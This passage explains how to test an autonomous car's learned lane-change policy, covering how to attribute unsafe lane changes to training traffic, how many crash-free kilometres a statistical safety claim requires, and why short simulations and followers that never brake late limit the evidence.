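To attribute an unsafe lane change to the training traffic, an investigator would need to know the gap and speeds the policy received as input, and when the follower began to brake. She would then need to retrain the policy with followers who sometimes brake late, and test both versions in the reconstructed situation. If the original changes lanes and the retrained version waits, and this holds across several training runs of each, the traffic is the likely cause. Normally, only the manufacturer has the software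 and records to do this.

### How many kilometres without a crash?

If crashes happen independently at an average rate of one every D kilometres, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−n/D). To support a claim that the true rate is no worse than one in D, the usual standard is that a car with exactly that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so well. That requires

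n = −ln(0.05) × D ≈ 3D

For one crash in 800,000 km, the car has to drive 2.4 million km without any. If it has crashes along the way, it needs more:

| Crashes during the test | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million km |
| 1 | 3.8 million km |
| 2 | 5.0 million km |

A hundred test cars driving 300 km a day would cover 2.4 million km in 80 days. If lane changes account for a tenth of crashes, as in the estimate for freeways that Wang, Chan and de La Fortelle cite, the comparable rate is one lane-change crash in 8 million km, and testing lane changes alone would take 24 million km, or more than two years. Retraining the policy in the meantime weakens the evidence, because the earlier kilometres tested a different policy.

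A good policy can easily fail such a test. One whose true crash rate is half the claimed rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 2.4 million km without a crash. Developers who want a reasonable chance of proving a modest improvement need a much longer test that allows for some crashes.

Yan and colleagues report no collisions on the ordinary multi-lane road in ten runs of 100 drives. Each drive lasted at most 40 seconds at an average of 7.3 m/s, so the total distance was at most 294 km. By the same formula, this result can at best support a claim of less than one crash per 98 km or so. More simulated driving could easily raise that distance, but it would reduce only the effect of chance. If no simulated follower ever brakes late, crashes of that kind will not appear however long the simulation runs.

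Measuring the gaps themselves takes far less driving. For every lane change on the road, a test car can record the distance and speed of the vehicle behind and calculate how hard that vehicle would have to brake. If none of 3,000 lane changes breaks the official limit, the true share that do is probably below one in a thousand. At one lane change every two minutes, collecting 3,000 takes 100 hours. The calculation should use the braking that the gap requires, as the United Nations formula does, rather than the follower's actual braking, because a distracted driver who hasn't noticed the car in front isn't braking.
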